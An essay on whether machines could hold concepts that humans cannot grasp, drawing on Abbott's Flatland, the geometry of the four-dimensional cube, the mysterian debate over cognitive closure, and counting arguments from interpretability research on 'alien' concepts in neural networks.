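# Human and machine concepts, and whether people can grasp what their senses do not equip them for

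## The claim that machines can think what people cannot, and the Flatland analogy

The usual argument that machines could think things people cannot starts from the origins of human thought. Evolution gave people senses and brains suited to life among solid objects in three-dimensional space, and these may limit the concepts people can form. (A concept, here, is a distinction that a mind or a machine draws and uses, such as "prime number", or "king safety" in chess.) Computers have no such history. Neural networks, the programs behind present-day artificial intelligence, learn from examples and work on long lists of numbers, and a mathematician can treat each list as a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A machine might therefore reason easily about things that people can never grasp. The standard illustration is Edwin Abbott Abbott's 1884 story *Flatland*, in which flat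 characters live in a plane and cannot conceive of a sphere.

*Dimensions of Spatial Perception*, an engineer's online essay from July 2025, states the claim plainly. Human eyes deliver flat images, which the mind fits to an existing three-dimensional model. A flat view of a three-dimensional graph therefore hides some of the data, and a flat view of a four-dimensional graph hides more. Developers could instead train a machine with simulated three- or four-dimensional vision, so that it takes in the whole graph at once, and the essay extends the same logic to ten or twenty dimensions. Such a machine might detect that two sets of data have the same shape even when their variables differ.

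The essay suggests that heliocentrism, relativity and quantum mechanics might have come much sooner to a mind that could take in data this way. This is speculation, and it would show at most that machines are faster, since people did find all three theories. The essay also concedes that people could learn to perceive four-dimensional space, given computer simulations and long practice, and says that machines will explain their discoveries by mapping them into fewer dimensions. It still warns that theories with too many dimensions "might remain beyond human comprehension", and that there may be too many new theories for anyone to keep up with. Only the first of these problems concerns what a human mind can hold, since the second is a shortage of time, which every scientist already faces.

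### The Sphere's visit to Flatland

Abbott was a classicist and theologian with no great love of mathematics. Stewart (2026), in *How ‘Flatland’ Explains Higher Dimensions Through Mathematical Fiction*, argues that the book's real mathematical subject is the fourth dimension, and that a Victorian reader struggling with four dimensions is in the same position as a flat creature struggling with three. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz had already lectured on geometry using an imaginary creature living on a surface, and Stewart thinks Abbott may have heard of this from a mutual acquaintance. Rucker, in *The Fourth Dimension*, states the analogy as "4-D is to 3-D as 3-D is to 2-D."

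The narrator of Abbott's *Flatland* is a Square. He and his neighbours see one another edge-on, so everybody looks like a line, and they work out shapes by touch and inference. One night a Sphere from three-dimensional space passes through the plane. Where a plane cuts through a sphere, the cross-section is a circle, so the Square finds only a circle when he walks round the stranger and feels him. The Sphere explains that he consists of many circles stacked on top of one another, ranging in size from a point to thirteen inches across. To prove it, he rises until the circle shrinks to a point and vanishes, then comes back down, and the circle grows again.

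Pythagoras' theorem gives the size of the circle at each moment. If the sphere has radius r and its centre is at height h above the plane, the circle has radius √(r² − h²). Abbott's sphere has a radius of 6.5 inches, so the Square meets a circle 12 inches across when the centre is 2.5 inches up, and 5 inches across when it is 6 inches up. The same formula holds one dimension higher. A four-dimensional ball passing through an ordinary room would look like a sphere that appeared from nowhere, grew, shrank and disappeared.

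The Square watches this and reasonably but wrongly concludes that his visitor is a circle that can change its size, and probably a conjuror. So the Sphere tries analogy. A moving point traces a line, which has two ends. A line moving sideways traces a square, which has four corners. Starting from the single point, the series is 1, 2, 4, and the Sphere asks for the next number. "Eight," says the Square, correctly. He also works out that the new figure will have six sides. Then he loses his temper and attacks the Sphere, because he can't make sense of his own correct answers.

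The Square believes in a third dimension only after the Sphere pulls him out of the plane, and once home he fails to convince anybody else. The most promising listener is his grandson, a clever Hexagon who had guessed from arithmetic, before the Sphere arrived, that 3³ must mean something in geometry. But a herald is in the street announcing the arrest of anyone who teaches such things, and the frightened boy takes it all back. The Square tries to show him a movement "Upward, not Northward", but ends up waving a shape about at random, and the boy laughs at him. The Square later confesses in public and is imprisoned for life. His brother, who saw the Sphere's changing circles, hears the explanation almost every week for seven years and still does not believe it. Abbott's plot combines two obstacles, the difficulty of understanding a third dimension and a law against teaching it, and only the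 first matters to the argument about machines.

### From eight corners to sixteen

The Sphere's number series is weaker than he makes it sound, because 1, 2, 4 need not be followed by 8. For example, zero, one, two and three straight cuts can divide a pancake into at most 1, 2, 4 and 7 pieces. The movement that produces a cube explains why it has 8 corners. When a figure moves in a direction in which it did not previously extend, each corner has a starting place and a finishing place, so the number of corners doubles. Each corner also traces a new edge, and each edge traces a new square.

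Moving a cube in a fourth direction, at right angles to the other three, therefore gives a shape with 16 corners. The shape has 32 edges, 24 from the cube's first and last positions and 8 traced by its corners as it moves. It has 24 squares, 12 from the first and last positions and 12 traced by the cube's edges. It is bounded by 8 cubes, 2 from the first and last positions and 6 traced by the cube's faces.

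| Figure | Spatial dimensions | Corners | Edges | Squares | Bounded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Line | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 points |
| Square | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 lines |
| Cube | 3 | 8 | 12 | 6 | 6 squares |
| Four-dimensional cube | 4 | 16 | 32 | 24 | 8 cubes |

Later in the book, the Square works out the 16 corners and the 8 bounding cubes himself by continuing the Sphere's two series. He is right, but analogy is not always this reliable. There are infinitely many regular polygons in the plane and five regular solids in space, and no one could guess from this that there are six regular figures in four dimensions. Science News' *Seeing in four dimensions* recounts these six, one of which has 600 tetrahedra for its faces. Analogy is even less reliable for knots. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does the Fourth Dimension Actually Look Like?* (2026), the topologist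 Maggie Miller discusses how any knotted loop comes undone in four dimensions, while spheres can form knots that do not. Analogy is a good source of guesses about a higher dimension, but calculation has to check them.

### The argument in three steps

Without the story, the argument looks like this:

1. Evolution and the senses fix which concepts people can form.
2. Machines have no such limit, and work natively in many dimensions.
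3. So some machine reasoning is closed to people.

Step 1 is a claim about people, so the evidence for it has to come from people. Some philosophers hold that human minds are subject to cognitive closure, meaning that the way they are built prevents them from forming the concepts needed to understand some things. Psychologists have run experiments, for instance by putting volunteers in simulated four-dimensional mazes. The concepts people have in fact acquired are also evidence, and Gärdenfors (2004), in *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, offers some support to both sides. Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist, thinks that some of the dimensions along which people compare things are innate or nearly so, probably including those of ordinary space, since natural selection would have worked against animals that represented space badly. People learn other dimensions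 later. Small children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the container, and learn to separate the two at about five. Newton separated mass from weight, a distinction with hardly any counterpart in perception, and physics students now routinely learn it. So evolution may well determine which dimensions people start with, but Step 1 requires a limit that no amount of learning can overcome.

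Step 2 is about machines, and measurements inside neural networks can test it. A layer of a network responds to each input with a list of numbers, its activation, which researchers treat as a point or an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. *LLMs and Beyond*, an essay on the language models behind chatbots, notes that these models operate in thousands of dimensions. It estimates that a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size in Meta's Llama models, can hold far more clearly distinguishable concepts than the human brain has synapses. This estimate doesn't show how much of that capacity a trained model uses, or whether its concepts differ from those people already have.

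Step 3 does not follow from the other two without the further premise that what a machine works out in many dimensions has no adequate translation into concepts that people have or could acquire. The July 2025 essay gives up most of that premise by predicting that machines will do the translating. Machine-only concepts are easily confused with alien ones. A machine-only concept is one that a machine uses and people do not yet have. An alien concept is a machine-only concept that people could not come to understand even with time, tools and good explanation. Finding machine-only concepts would be interesting, but step 3 requires alien ones. The relevant evidence comes from attempts to teach people what machines have learned, from the way mathematicians handle objects they cannot picture, and from formal arguments about whether an unlearnable concept is possible.

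### Two meanings of "dimension"

Much of the argument's appeal depends on two meanings of the word "dimension". A spatial dimension is an independent direction in which things can extend or move, and everyday space has three. A representational dimension is one of the numbers needed to specify an internal state, or to locate an item in a space of similarities, and it need not stand for a direction in physical space. Gärdenfors's examples include temperature, weight, brightness and pitch, alongside height, width and depth. Describing a particle in Newtonian mechanics takes eight dimensions: three for position, one for time, one for mass and three for force. Engineers use that description daily without needing to picture an eight-dimensional space.

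The number of dimensions grows quickly when each variable counts as one. In *How High-Dimensional Mathematics Rules Our World*, Skuse describes how a person becomes a point in a space of hundreds of dimensions when a government stores census answers, and how a cell becomes a point in a space of tens of thousands when biologists record the activity of its genes. Skuse distinguishes these dimensions from those of the universe, but the two are easy to confuse because the same mathematics of coordinates, distances and angles applies to both.

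Flatland is about spatial dimensions, whereas the thousands of dimensions in a language model are representational. The Sphere can take a tablet out of a locked cupboard because he can move in a direction that the Square cannot. A language model has no such extra direction, since it runs on chips in ordinary space, and anyone with access to it can print out its numbers. If dimensions are counted by how many numbers it takes to specify an internal state, people are high-dimensional too, because a human brain has tens of billions of neurons, so working in many dimensions does not by itself separate machines from people. The analogy might still hold if the relations among a model's numbers are as foreign to people as "upward" is to the Square, but someone would have to show that they are.

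### Describing, using and picturing

"Grasp" can also mean several things. A person may be able to describe a thing by stating correctly what it is, use it by reasoning or acting with it reliably, or picture it as one imagines a cube. The four-dimensional cube shows that a person can have some of these abilities without the others.

A four-dimensional cube is the set of all lists of four numbers between 0 and 1, and its corners are the 16 lists that contain only zeros and ones. With a little practice, a person can use this description to answer questions about the cube. Two corners share an edge when their lists differ in exactly one place, so the shortest path along the edges from 0000 to 1111 has four steps, and there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 such paths. The straight line between those corners has length √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, which is twice the side, while the diagonal of an ordinary cube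 is √3 times the side. Someone who can reliably answer questions like these is using the concept of a four-dimensional cube, whether or not they can picture one.

A four-dimensional cube is hard to picture. The familiar drawing shows a small cube inside a large one with the corners joined, and the caption to an illustration for Bischoff's *Strange things happen in four dimensions* calls this the closest approximation available. The drawing is distorted, because the eight bounding cubes are all the same size but it makes one large and one small and squashes the other six. Miller, according to Quanta Magazine, pictures four-dimensional spaces as a reel of three-dimensional snapshots. The Sphere also offered the Square a series of slices in order, but it didn't help the Square. It is hard to say whether a mathematician's trained command of the slices amounts to picturing four-dimensional space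 or is a very skilled way of using the concept, though the second description is safer because it claims less.

In 1641, in the sixth of the *Meditations on First Philosophy*, René Descartes distinguished describing a figure from picturing it. He could imagine a triangle and see its three lines as if they were present. He could understand a figure with a thousand sides just as easily, but his image of it was a blur, no different from his image of a figure with ten thousand. Both figures are flat, so picturing can fail even in two dimensions when a figure has too many parts, and we can still understand the figure just as well. An inability to picture something is therefore poor evidence for cognitive closure. When the rulers of Flatland put the Square on trial, they ask him to convey what a cube is by some means other than listing its sides and angles. They want a picture, but he can supply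 only a description, and they treat his failure as proof that he has nothing to tell them.

### What the Square learned

In Abbott's *Flatland*, the Square comes to understand the third dimension with some effort, which complicates the case for closure that the Sphere's first visit suggests. The first cube he sees looks to him like a highly irregular flat figure, because he has no experience of light, shade and perspective. The Sphere moves the objects and lamps about and lets him handle everything, until he can readily tell a circle from a sphere and a plane figure from a solid. The Sphere lives in a richer space but has the same prejudice he scolded the Square for. When the Square asks to see the fourth dimension, the Sphere answers that the very idea is "utterly inconceivable", though he admits the mistake in a later dream.

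A defender of closure can reply that the Square needed a journey into the third dimension, and that nobody can take human beings into a fourth. The nearest substitute is a simulation on a screen, which the July 2025 essay proposes. The Square's understanding also fades. Eleven months after his return, he shuts his eyes and tries to see a cube, but fails. He manages it afterwards, but is never again sure he has it right. By the preface to the second edition, he can accept "height", which he had understood for a single day, only "by faith". Abbott could have written a Square who practised longer and remembered more, so we cannot tell from the plot whether real people with training would do better.

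## Philosophical arguments about the limits of human thought

Philosophers who argue about the limits of human thought usually discuss consciousness, free will or the self, rather than extra dimensions. Centuries of work on these subjects have produced little agreement. From the 1970s onwards, Noam Chomsky, Jerry Fodor and Colin McGinn argued that people have one particular kind of mind, and that no kind of mind can think everything. Their critics call them the "new mysterians". If the mysterians are right, the claim that evolution limits which concepts people can form has support that does not depend on machines.

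### The case for limits

Fodor's argument is the most general. Fodor (1983), in *Modularity of Mind*, held that parts of the mind are specialised systems that people are born with. He added that anything able to learn must have some structure of its own (a brick has none, and learns nothing), and that this structure will let it form some beliefs and not others. There are therefore bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

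1. Human minds have a built-in structure.
2. A mind with a built-in structure can form only some of the possible beliefs.
3. A mind that can form only some of the possible beliefs cannot reach some important truths.
4. So human minds cannot reach some important truths.

Fodor thought that every finite thinker has limits on what it can think, not just humans or other products of evolution. A machine would therefore have limits too, though perhaps different ones.

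Chomsky argues from biology that human thought has limits. He distinguishes problems, which people can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. The genes that let a human embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, thinks it a "truism" that the same holds for thought. Rats, he says, never learn to run a maze whose correct turns follow the prime numbers, no matter how long they train, because they lack the concept. What counts as a mystery always depends on the species. Ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that people cannot match unaided, though Chomsky concedes that people can sometimes do as well with instruments.

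Chomsky thinks we should be grateful for limits, since an organism whose genes ruled nothing out would grow into a shapeless blob. He also argues that a search can go on for ever and still leave things out, just as English has infinitely many sentences but none in Greek, and the infinite series of whole numbers never includes the square root of 2. This is his answer to optimists such as the physicist David Deutsch, whom Scientific American's *Is science infinite?* quotes as thinking that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery".

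McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989) gives the standard definition of cognitive closure. A kind of mind is closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot be extended to grasp it. The property may still be real, and even quite simple. Monkeys, for example, presumably cannot grasp the property of being an electron.

McGinn then argues that people are closed to the solution of one particular problem, how the brain produces consciousness. Some natural property of the brain must be responsible, he says, because the alternative is a miracle. He calls the property P and considers the two places where people might look for it:

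- **Introspection.** Looking inward acquaints us with pains and colours, but not with how they depend on the brain. Nor does it acquaint us with the experiences of creatures whose senses differ from ours, such as bats, and a full theory would have to cover those as well.
- **Observation of the brain.** The senses present things laid out in space, and McGinn can think of no spatial property that would make it clear why a piece of tissue is conscious.

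Scientists can infer things they cannot observe, so McGinn also argues that no inference from observations of the brain will ever lead them to P. He thinks that people form concepts of unobserved things by extending what they have observed, as when they conceive of molecules as very small objects, and that physical observations require only physical explanations. On his view, greater intelligence would not help, because our descendants would still form concepts in the same way, but a differently built mind might find the problem easy.

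McGinn makes an exception for mathematical concepts, which seem to him not to depend on perception or introspection. When he tries to imagine a mind that could understand how consciousness arises, he imagines one that forms all its concepts the way we form mathematical ones. This exception matters for the Flatland analogy because, even if his argument succeeds, it gives no reason to think that people cannot grasp a four-dimensional cube or a space of four thousand dimensions.

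### A dog and the prime numbers

Mysterians also appeal to other animals, where closure is much less controversial. Their argument runs:

1. A dog can never understand prime numbers, and a monkey can never understand electrons.
2. This is because evolution gave each species a mind suited to some tasks and not to others.
3. Evolution produced the human mind in the same way.
4. So there may be truths that human beings can never understand.

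The conclusion is only that human cognitive closure is possible. Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, compares it with the philosopher Thomas Reid's suggestion that there might be life on other planets because, like the Earth, they are lit by the sun and have moons. Reid gave people a reason to take the idea seriously, but he had not found any life.

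Daniel Dennett thought the comparison with animals failed even at this modest task. In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), a hostile review of a book by McGinn, he points out that a monkey cannot understand questions about electrons any more than the answers: "The monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit." People, however, can ask how the brain produces consciousness, because they have language. Dennett challenges McGinn to produce a real creature that definitely understands some question but definitely could never understand its answer.

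Dennett also uses Chomsky's and Fodor's own work to argue against them. Both credit people with the ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences, so he argues that people must be able to understand whichever sentences best state the solution to the problem of free will. In his 1995 book *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, he illustrates this with the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all possible books. One volume must be the best account of free will possible in under five hundred pages of short English sentences.

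I don't think the library settles much.

A mysterian could fairly reply that way, because the best account in English might still be a poor one if the subject needs concepts that English cannot express. A reader can also understand each sentence without understanding the book, just as someone can know every word in a long proof and have no idea why it works.

McGinn had already described a creature of the kind Dennett wanted, though an imaginary one. It has the sort of mind that David Hume wrongly thought people have, in which every idea is a copy of a sensation. Such a creature could notice that the pressure of a gas rises with its temperature and wonder why, but it could never find the answer because it could not form the idea of an atom. The example shows that a mind could understand a question but not its answer. It doesn't show that any such mind exists, and McGinn's real-life example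 is human children, who outgrow the limitation.

In 2003, the philosopher Uriah Kriegel went further than Dennett. He called it a "conceptual truth" that if we can formulate a problem, we can formulate its solution, because to understand a question is to understand its possible answers. This is convincing for "Is there a largest prime number?", which has two possible answers that anyone who understands the question also understands. It is much less convincing for questions that begin with "how" or "why", since a person can ask how the brain produces consciousness without having any candidate answer in mind. Demircioglu notes that somebody who asks what physicists mean by "space-time" has asked a question about space-time, but may know almost nothing else about it. In a second paper, *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017), Demircioglu also rejects Kriegel's direct argument against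 McGinn.

Demircioglu defends the animal analogy mainly by distinguishing linguistic from non-linguistic closure. Closure is linguistic if a creature would have to understand questions about a thing to grasp it, and non-linguistic otherwise. Demircioglu quotes Dennett's remark that chimpanzees may readily grasp things that dogs cannot. Chimpanzees presumably don't do this by asking questions, so the dog's failure must have some cause other than a lack of questions. Language would not protect people against that kind of failure, so they might be unable to grasp some truths, just as dogs cannot grasp some things that chimpanzees can.

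This seems enough to save the analogy as an argument for a bare possibility. Whether the analogy extends to scientific theories is less clear. It is hard to see how anyone could grasp the theory of electrons without understanding questions about electrons, so closure to a theory looks like the linguistic kind, where Dennett's reply is strongest. Demircioglu finds it unclear which kind of closure McGinn had in mind for consciousness.

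### Imagining a thing and representing it

McGinn's critics also accuse him of confusing two meanings of "understand". Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish being unable to produce the true theory of something (representational closure) from being unable to make intuitive sense of that theory once we have it (psychological closure). Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy makes intuitive sense but is false, while quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions even though hardly anyone can make intuitive sense of a particle that is in two places at once. McGinn writes in a 1993 book that "the head spins in theoretical disarray" when we think about mind and brain. Vlerick and Boudry reply that we cannot infer from this psychological state whether scientists can find the theory.

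The charge is only partly fair to the 1989 paper. McGinn suspects closure there because he is baffled, but his argument is about how people form concepts, and therefore what they can represent. Its weak point is the step about perception, where he asks readers to think of anything they might perceive in a brain that would remove the mystery, and expects them to fail. Their failure would be one of imagination, and a scientist might still arrive at the right theory without being able to imagine how it could be true.

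Vlerick and Boudry say that McGinn overlooks this last possibility, but he did consider something close to it. He considered that we might have P and still feel baffled, because we know our minds by introspection and our brains by perception. He doubted this, asking whether we would still be baffled if God simply gave us P. We may well be, since many physicists still find quantum mechanics baffling after a century.

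Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, apply the distinction to the four-dimensional cube, which mathematicians can certainly represent but may be unable to imagine. On this account, Flatland's Square was never closed to the third dimension in the sense that matters to science, because he could count a cube's corners even though he could not show anyone a cube.

Boudry raises a complication in a 2019 essay for The Conversation. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a giant computer works out that the answer to the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything is 42, and nobody knows what it means. Boudry compares this to quantum mechanics, but physicists can calculate with quantum mechanics and build devices that depend on it, whereas the people given the answer 42 can only repeat it. A defender of closure could therefore accept everything Vlerick and Boudry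 say about imagination and still hold that there are some true theories we could state but not understand or use.

Boudry and colleagues also complain that Chomsky overlooks the possibility that science will go beyond what people can comprehend, but his 2014 lecture is largely about a case in which he thinks it did. Galileo and Descartes would accept an explanation only if a craftsman could in principle build a machine that worked the same way, with parts pushing on other parts. Newton's gravity did not meet this standard because it acts across empty space. Newton himself thought this absurd and spent years looking for an alternative. Later physicists got used to it and, as Chomsky sees it, lowered their aims from making the world intelligible to making theories of the world intelligible. Chomsky treats gravity as evidence of a human limit, but his critics could cite the same history to show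 how little such a limit has hindered science.

### Tools for thinking

Vlerick objects to the third line of Fodor's argument, which moves from a limit on beliefs to truths that nobody can reach. Different minds can represent the same thing in different ways. One creature might locate a point by its coordinates. Another might be unable to think in coordinates but zoom in on the point through a series of nested frames. If the first frame is one metre wide and the creature halves the width each time, the frame is less than a millimetre wide after ten steps, and the halving can continue indefinitely. Both creatures can find the point, so a limit on *how* people represent the world need not be a limit on *what* they can represent. Fodor's defenders can accept this and still doubt that every truth can be represented in human terms. Vlerick does not claim that every truth can be. He allows that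 closure is possible and denies only that it follows from our minds having a built-in structure.

He also objects that mysterians judge what the mind can grasp without considering the tools people think with. McGinn remarks that people walk easily, swim with effort and should not attempt to fly. Vlerick replies that people do fly, in aeroplanes. Dennett makes the same point about long division, which he thinks nobody would grasp without something to write on.

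Boudry and colleagues list several kinds of tool. Instruments turn ultraviolet light and gravitational waves into signals that people can see or hear. People can use writing and mathematics to record more than anyone could remember, and a scientific community can understand work such as the discovery of the Higgs boson even when no member understands all of it. Metaphors help people make sense of the results, and one metaphor can build on another. Ernest Rutherford explained the atom by comparing it to the solar system, and Newton had earlier explained orbits by imagining a cannon fired from a mountaintop. Since people can combine these tools and keep inventing more, Boudry and colleagues see no point at which understanding must stop. They expect any limit to feel like a swamp, where each step takes more effort than the last, rather than a wall.

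They illustrate this with alien anthropologists who visit the Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens report that humans, having evolved among medium-sized objects at low speeds and in weak gravity, will never understand curved space-time. Human biology has changed little since then, yet people now understand it. Quantum mechanics is a less fanciful example. Beginners have to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results, while experts often know roughly what the answer should be before they start, and can sense that a conclusion is mistaken before they can say why. Experts still need the mathematics, but their intuition improves.

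A mysterian can reply that the history of science is a biased sample, because it records the problems people solved and leaves out any truths they could not grasp. The mysterian can add that instruments help only if their users can form a concept of what they detect, so a particle detector would not help a monkey understand electrons. A set of tools can also be open-ended without being complete, as Chomsky's example of the whole numbers shows. Finally, anyone who appeals to collaboration concedes that if only the community understands something, each individual scientist has met a limit.

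In his best reply, which concerns the monkey, Vlerick denies that tools merely add power to a fixed way of thinking. He cites Immanuel Kant, who argued in the eighteenth century that the human mind could only conceive of space and time as independent and absolute. If Kant had been right, nobody could have thought of relativity, but Einstein did, with the help of mathematics that others had developed. This is a strong example against inferring the limits of thought from the limits of intuition. However, it is only one success, and a mysterian can say that consciousness, or something nobody has yet noticed, will be different.

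### Davidson, Nagel and the people who stay nine

Donald Davidson offered a more radical objection in his 1974 essay "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme". He thought that if two languages translate into each other, their speakers share a conceptual scheme, so people with a wholly different scheme would speak a language that we could not translate. But we work out what strangers mean by assuming that they are mostly right about the things around them and matching their sentences to those things. If this never worked, we would have no good reason to think that they were speaking a language.

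Davidson argues that we cannot make sense of a language that is largely true and wholly untranslatable. He rejects the suggestion that its speakers' sentences might be true even though we could never tell. His argument uses the logician Alfred Tarski's account of truth. To explain truth for French, we need a theory that yields statements such as "'La neige est blanche' is true if and only if snow is white", where "snow is white" translates the French sentence. Davidson argues that we have no idea of truth for a language that doesn't rely on translation in this way. He adds that when only part of a language resists translation, nothing forces us to say that its speakers have different concepts, since we could equally say that they have different beliefs.

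Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Some people, he says, have a permanent mental age of nine and could never understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. Nagel imagines a whole species like them. We can translate their language into part of ours, but much of what we say has no translation into theirs. If the rest of us had never existed, relativity would still be true, though nobody would be able to understand it. Nagel thinks that we may be in the same position. Beings might have existed who could understand truths that we cannot, and those truths do not depend on such beings existing.

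Nagel then imagines that one of the nine-year-olds takes up philosophy and wonders whether there are things that his people could never conceive of. In the example there are such things, so a colleague who used Davidson's argument to tell him that the idea made no sense would be wrong. McGinn, in *Mysterianism Revisited*, makes the same realism the first tenet of his position: "Unknowability does not imply non-existence."

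Davidson and Nagel are partly addressing different cases. Davidson's argument is strongest against a conceptual scheme that has nothing in common with ours, while the people in Nagel's example have a great deal in common with us. An alien concept could likewise belong to a mind whose other concepts we understand quite well, so Davidson does not rule out alien concepts in general. He does show that anyone who claims to have found one must explain why it is a concept rather than noise or an unfamiliar belief.

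Nagel's example also comes close to meeting Dennett's challenge. His nine-year-olds have language and can ask why the planets move as they do, but Nagel supposes that they can never understand the full answer. Dennett could reply that they lack memory and patience, which notebooks and good teachers might supply, or that ordinary adults have crossed a threshold that nine-year-olds have not. Nagel assumes that there is no such threshold or that there are others above it, and the example cannot show whether he is right.

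### Where the limits lie

Fodor and Chomsky do not prove that any particular truth is beyond human reach. McGinn tried to prove this of a truth about consciousness, and in 1993 he proposed a reason why people fail to understand it. He conjectured that people understand things by breaking them into elements and finding laws for how the elements combine, as physicists do with particles and linguists with words, and that consciousness cannot be broken down this way. Vlerick objects that sciences that rely on statistics, such as epidemiology and economics, don't seem to fit this pattern either, yet people practise them.

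Boudry and colleagues see a paradox in any such attempt. To know that the human mind is unsuited to understanding consciousness, McGinn would have to know a good deal about consciousness, which he says is impossible. They think a mysterian should have to show that no possible combination of present or future tools would bring us any closer to a solution. Nobody could meet that standard, because nobody can list tools that haven't been invented yet. For the same reason, nobody can show that there will be a tool for every problem. Boudry and colleagues accept that some theories may never be fully understood. Dennett, despite his scorn, agreed with McGinn that some things might in principle defy human understanding for ever.

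So argument alone can establish that human thought may have limits, but not where they are. Chomsky thought people could look for those limits by experiment, studying the scope of the human mind scientifically, as they would a rat's.

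## Formal arguments for and against concepts that people could never understand

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by tracing the steps of its computation. It can succeed only if people can follow those steps, so its researchers have a practical reason to care about the limits of human understanding. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare the concepts a machine can understand with those its human interpreter can. The two sets overlap, and a concept is alien if only the machine has it and it matters to the machine's computation. If such concepts exist, they are a case of McGinn's cognitive closure applied to the workings of a machine.

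Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe alien concepts as "effectively untranslatable" into human terms. That is a weaker condition, since people can learn a concept they cannot translate, as physics students do with mass.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi counter the idea of alien concepts with a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of any intelligence in a certain class, given enough time, memory aids, other tools and concise explanations. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments for either form, but invite others to make the conjecture precise and then prove it.

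The principle will be hard to make precise, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not define the class of minds it covers. If the class contains only minds that people can understand, the strong principle is true by definition. If it contains every possible mind, the strong principle is an extremely bold claim. The weak principle needs a measure of "most", and they suggest the share of variation in a network's behaviour that people can explain. By that measure, a network could pass with 95 per cent explained even if the other 5 per cent contained the one thing its users needed to know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that if the weak principle is false, interpretability researchers should consider changing direction, and that if the strong one is true, people can eventually learn whatever machines discover.

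### Counting properties and descriptions

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that there could be many concepts that people lack. They define a "xeno-representation" as a distinction that a language model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. Their formal argument compares the number of possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions.

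The state of a network at a given layer is its activation, a list of numbers. In this argument, a property is any set of states, whether it is the set of states in which the network is about to refuse a request or a set chosen at random. A description is a finite string of symbols, which may be words, equations or computer code.

Suppose first that the numbers in an activation can take infinitely many values. Then there are more properties than descriptions, by a theorem of the nineteenth-century mathematician Georg Cantor. One way to prove it is as follows:

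1. List all the finite strings, with shorter ones first and strings of equal length in alphabetical order. Every description now has a place in the list.
2. Choose an endless series of different states, and pair the first state with the first string, the second with the second, and so on.
3. Build a new property one state at a time. If the string paired with a state describes a property that includes that state, leave the state out. Otherwise, put it in.
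4. The new property disagrees with every described property about at least one state, so no string in the list describes it.

These four steps can't be stated in the original language, although they look like a description of the new property. They rely on a rule that matches each string to the property it describes, and the original language can't express that rule without contradicting itself. A richer language could express it, but the same steps would then yield a property that the richer language can't describe. People can therefore keep extending their languages forever without being able to describe every property.

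Real networks store numbers to a fixed precision, so they have a finite number of states, N. A property either includes or excludes each state, so there are 2^N possible properties. With N = 10 there are 1,024, and ten binary digits are enough to describe any of them. For example, 1010101010 picks out the odd-numbered states. Every property therefore has a description, and the only remaining question is how long it has to be.

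Some properties must have long descriptions, whatever code is used. There are only 1,022 binary strings of one to nine digits, so at least two of the 1,024 properties need ten digits or more. Only 126 strings have six digits or fewer, so at most about one property in eight can have a description at least four digits shorter than ten.

People can easily handle ten digits, but the number of digits needed grows very quickly. A layer of 4,096 numbers, each stored as 16 binary digits, has up to 2^65,536 possible states, and describing a patternless property of them takes about one binary digit per state. Written in decimal, the length of that description is a 19,729-digit number, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits.

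### Properties that a network uses

Hardly any of these properties play a role in how the network works, and Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most are arbitrary divisions of the space of states. They count something as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and affects what the network does next. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a condition from Jacqueline Harding, that the network must be able to misrepresent what it tracks. Researchers can test for this by copying activity from one input into the processing of another and checking whether the network then treats the second input as something it isn't.

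The counting argument is much weaker if a concept has to be one that a network uses. If a property affects what a network does next, that effect follows from the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Eight billion weights of 16 binary digits each fit in a 16-gigabyte file. That file, plus a note identifying the layer and the effect, is a finite description of any distinction the network uses. It is far shorter than the list for a patternless property, so a real network does not use the properties that would take longer than the universe allows to describe.

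Nobody understands a network by reading 16 gigabytes of numbers. A distinction might have a description that fits on a disk but none short enough for a person to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give some reason for hope, because they connect understanding with compression. A network that performs well on new cases must have learned regularities in its training data, and regularities make short descriptions possible. But they don't guarantee a description short enough for a person to understand. A million-digit description would be much shorter than the full file and still be useless to a reader.

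The count also applies to people. Ten neurons that can each either fire or stay silent have 1,024 joint states and therefore 2^1,024 properties, a number with 309 digits. It would be strange to conclude that ten neurons contain thoughts their owner can never grasp. Machines also have too few descriptions for all their own properties, since their reports are finite strings too. A machine with ten states has 1,024 properties and can't represent each one with a different state. If the count shows that people can't describe most properties, it shows the same for machines.

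Pierucci and colleagues say the count shows only what is possible. They leave experiments to determine whether trained models use any distinctions that people cannot express.

### Locating a representation and interpreting it

The experiments that Pierucci and colleagues propose separate two tasks that interpretability researchers usually combine, which are finding a representation and what it does, and saying what it means. In most research, people start from the meaning by choosing a familiar idea, such as refusal or sentiment, and looking for network activity that goes with it. Pierucci and colleagues point out that this method will mostly find familiar ideas, whatever else the network contains.

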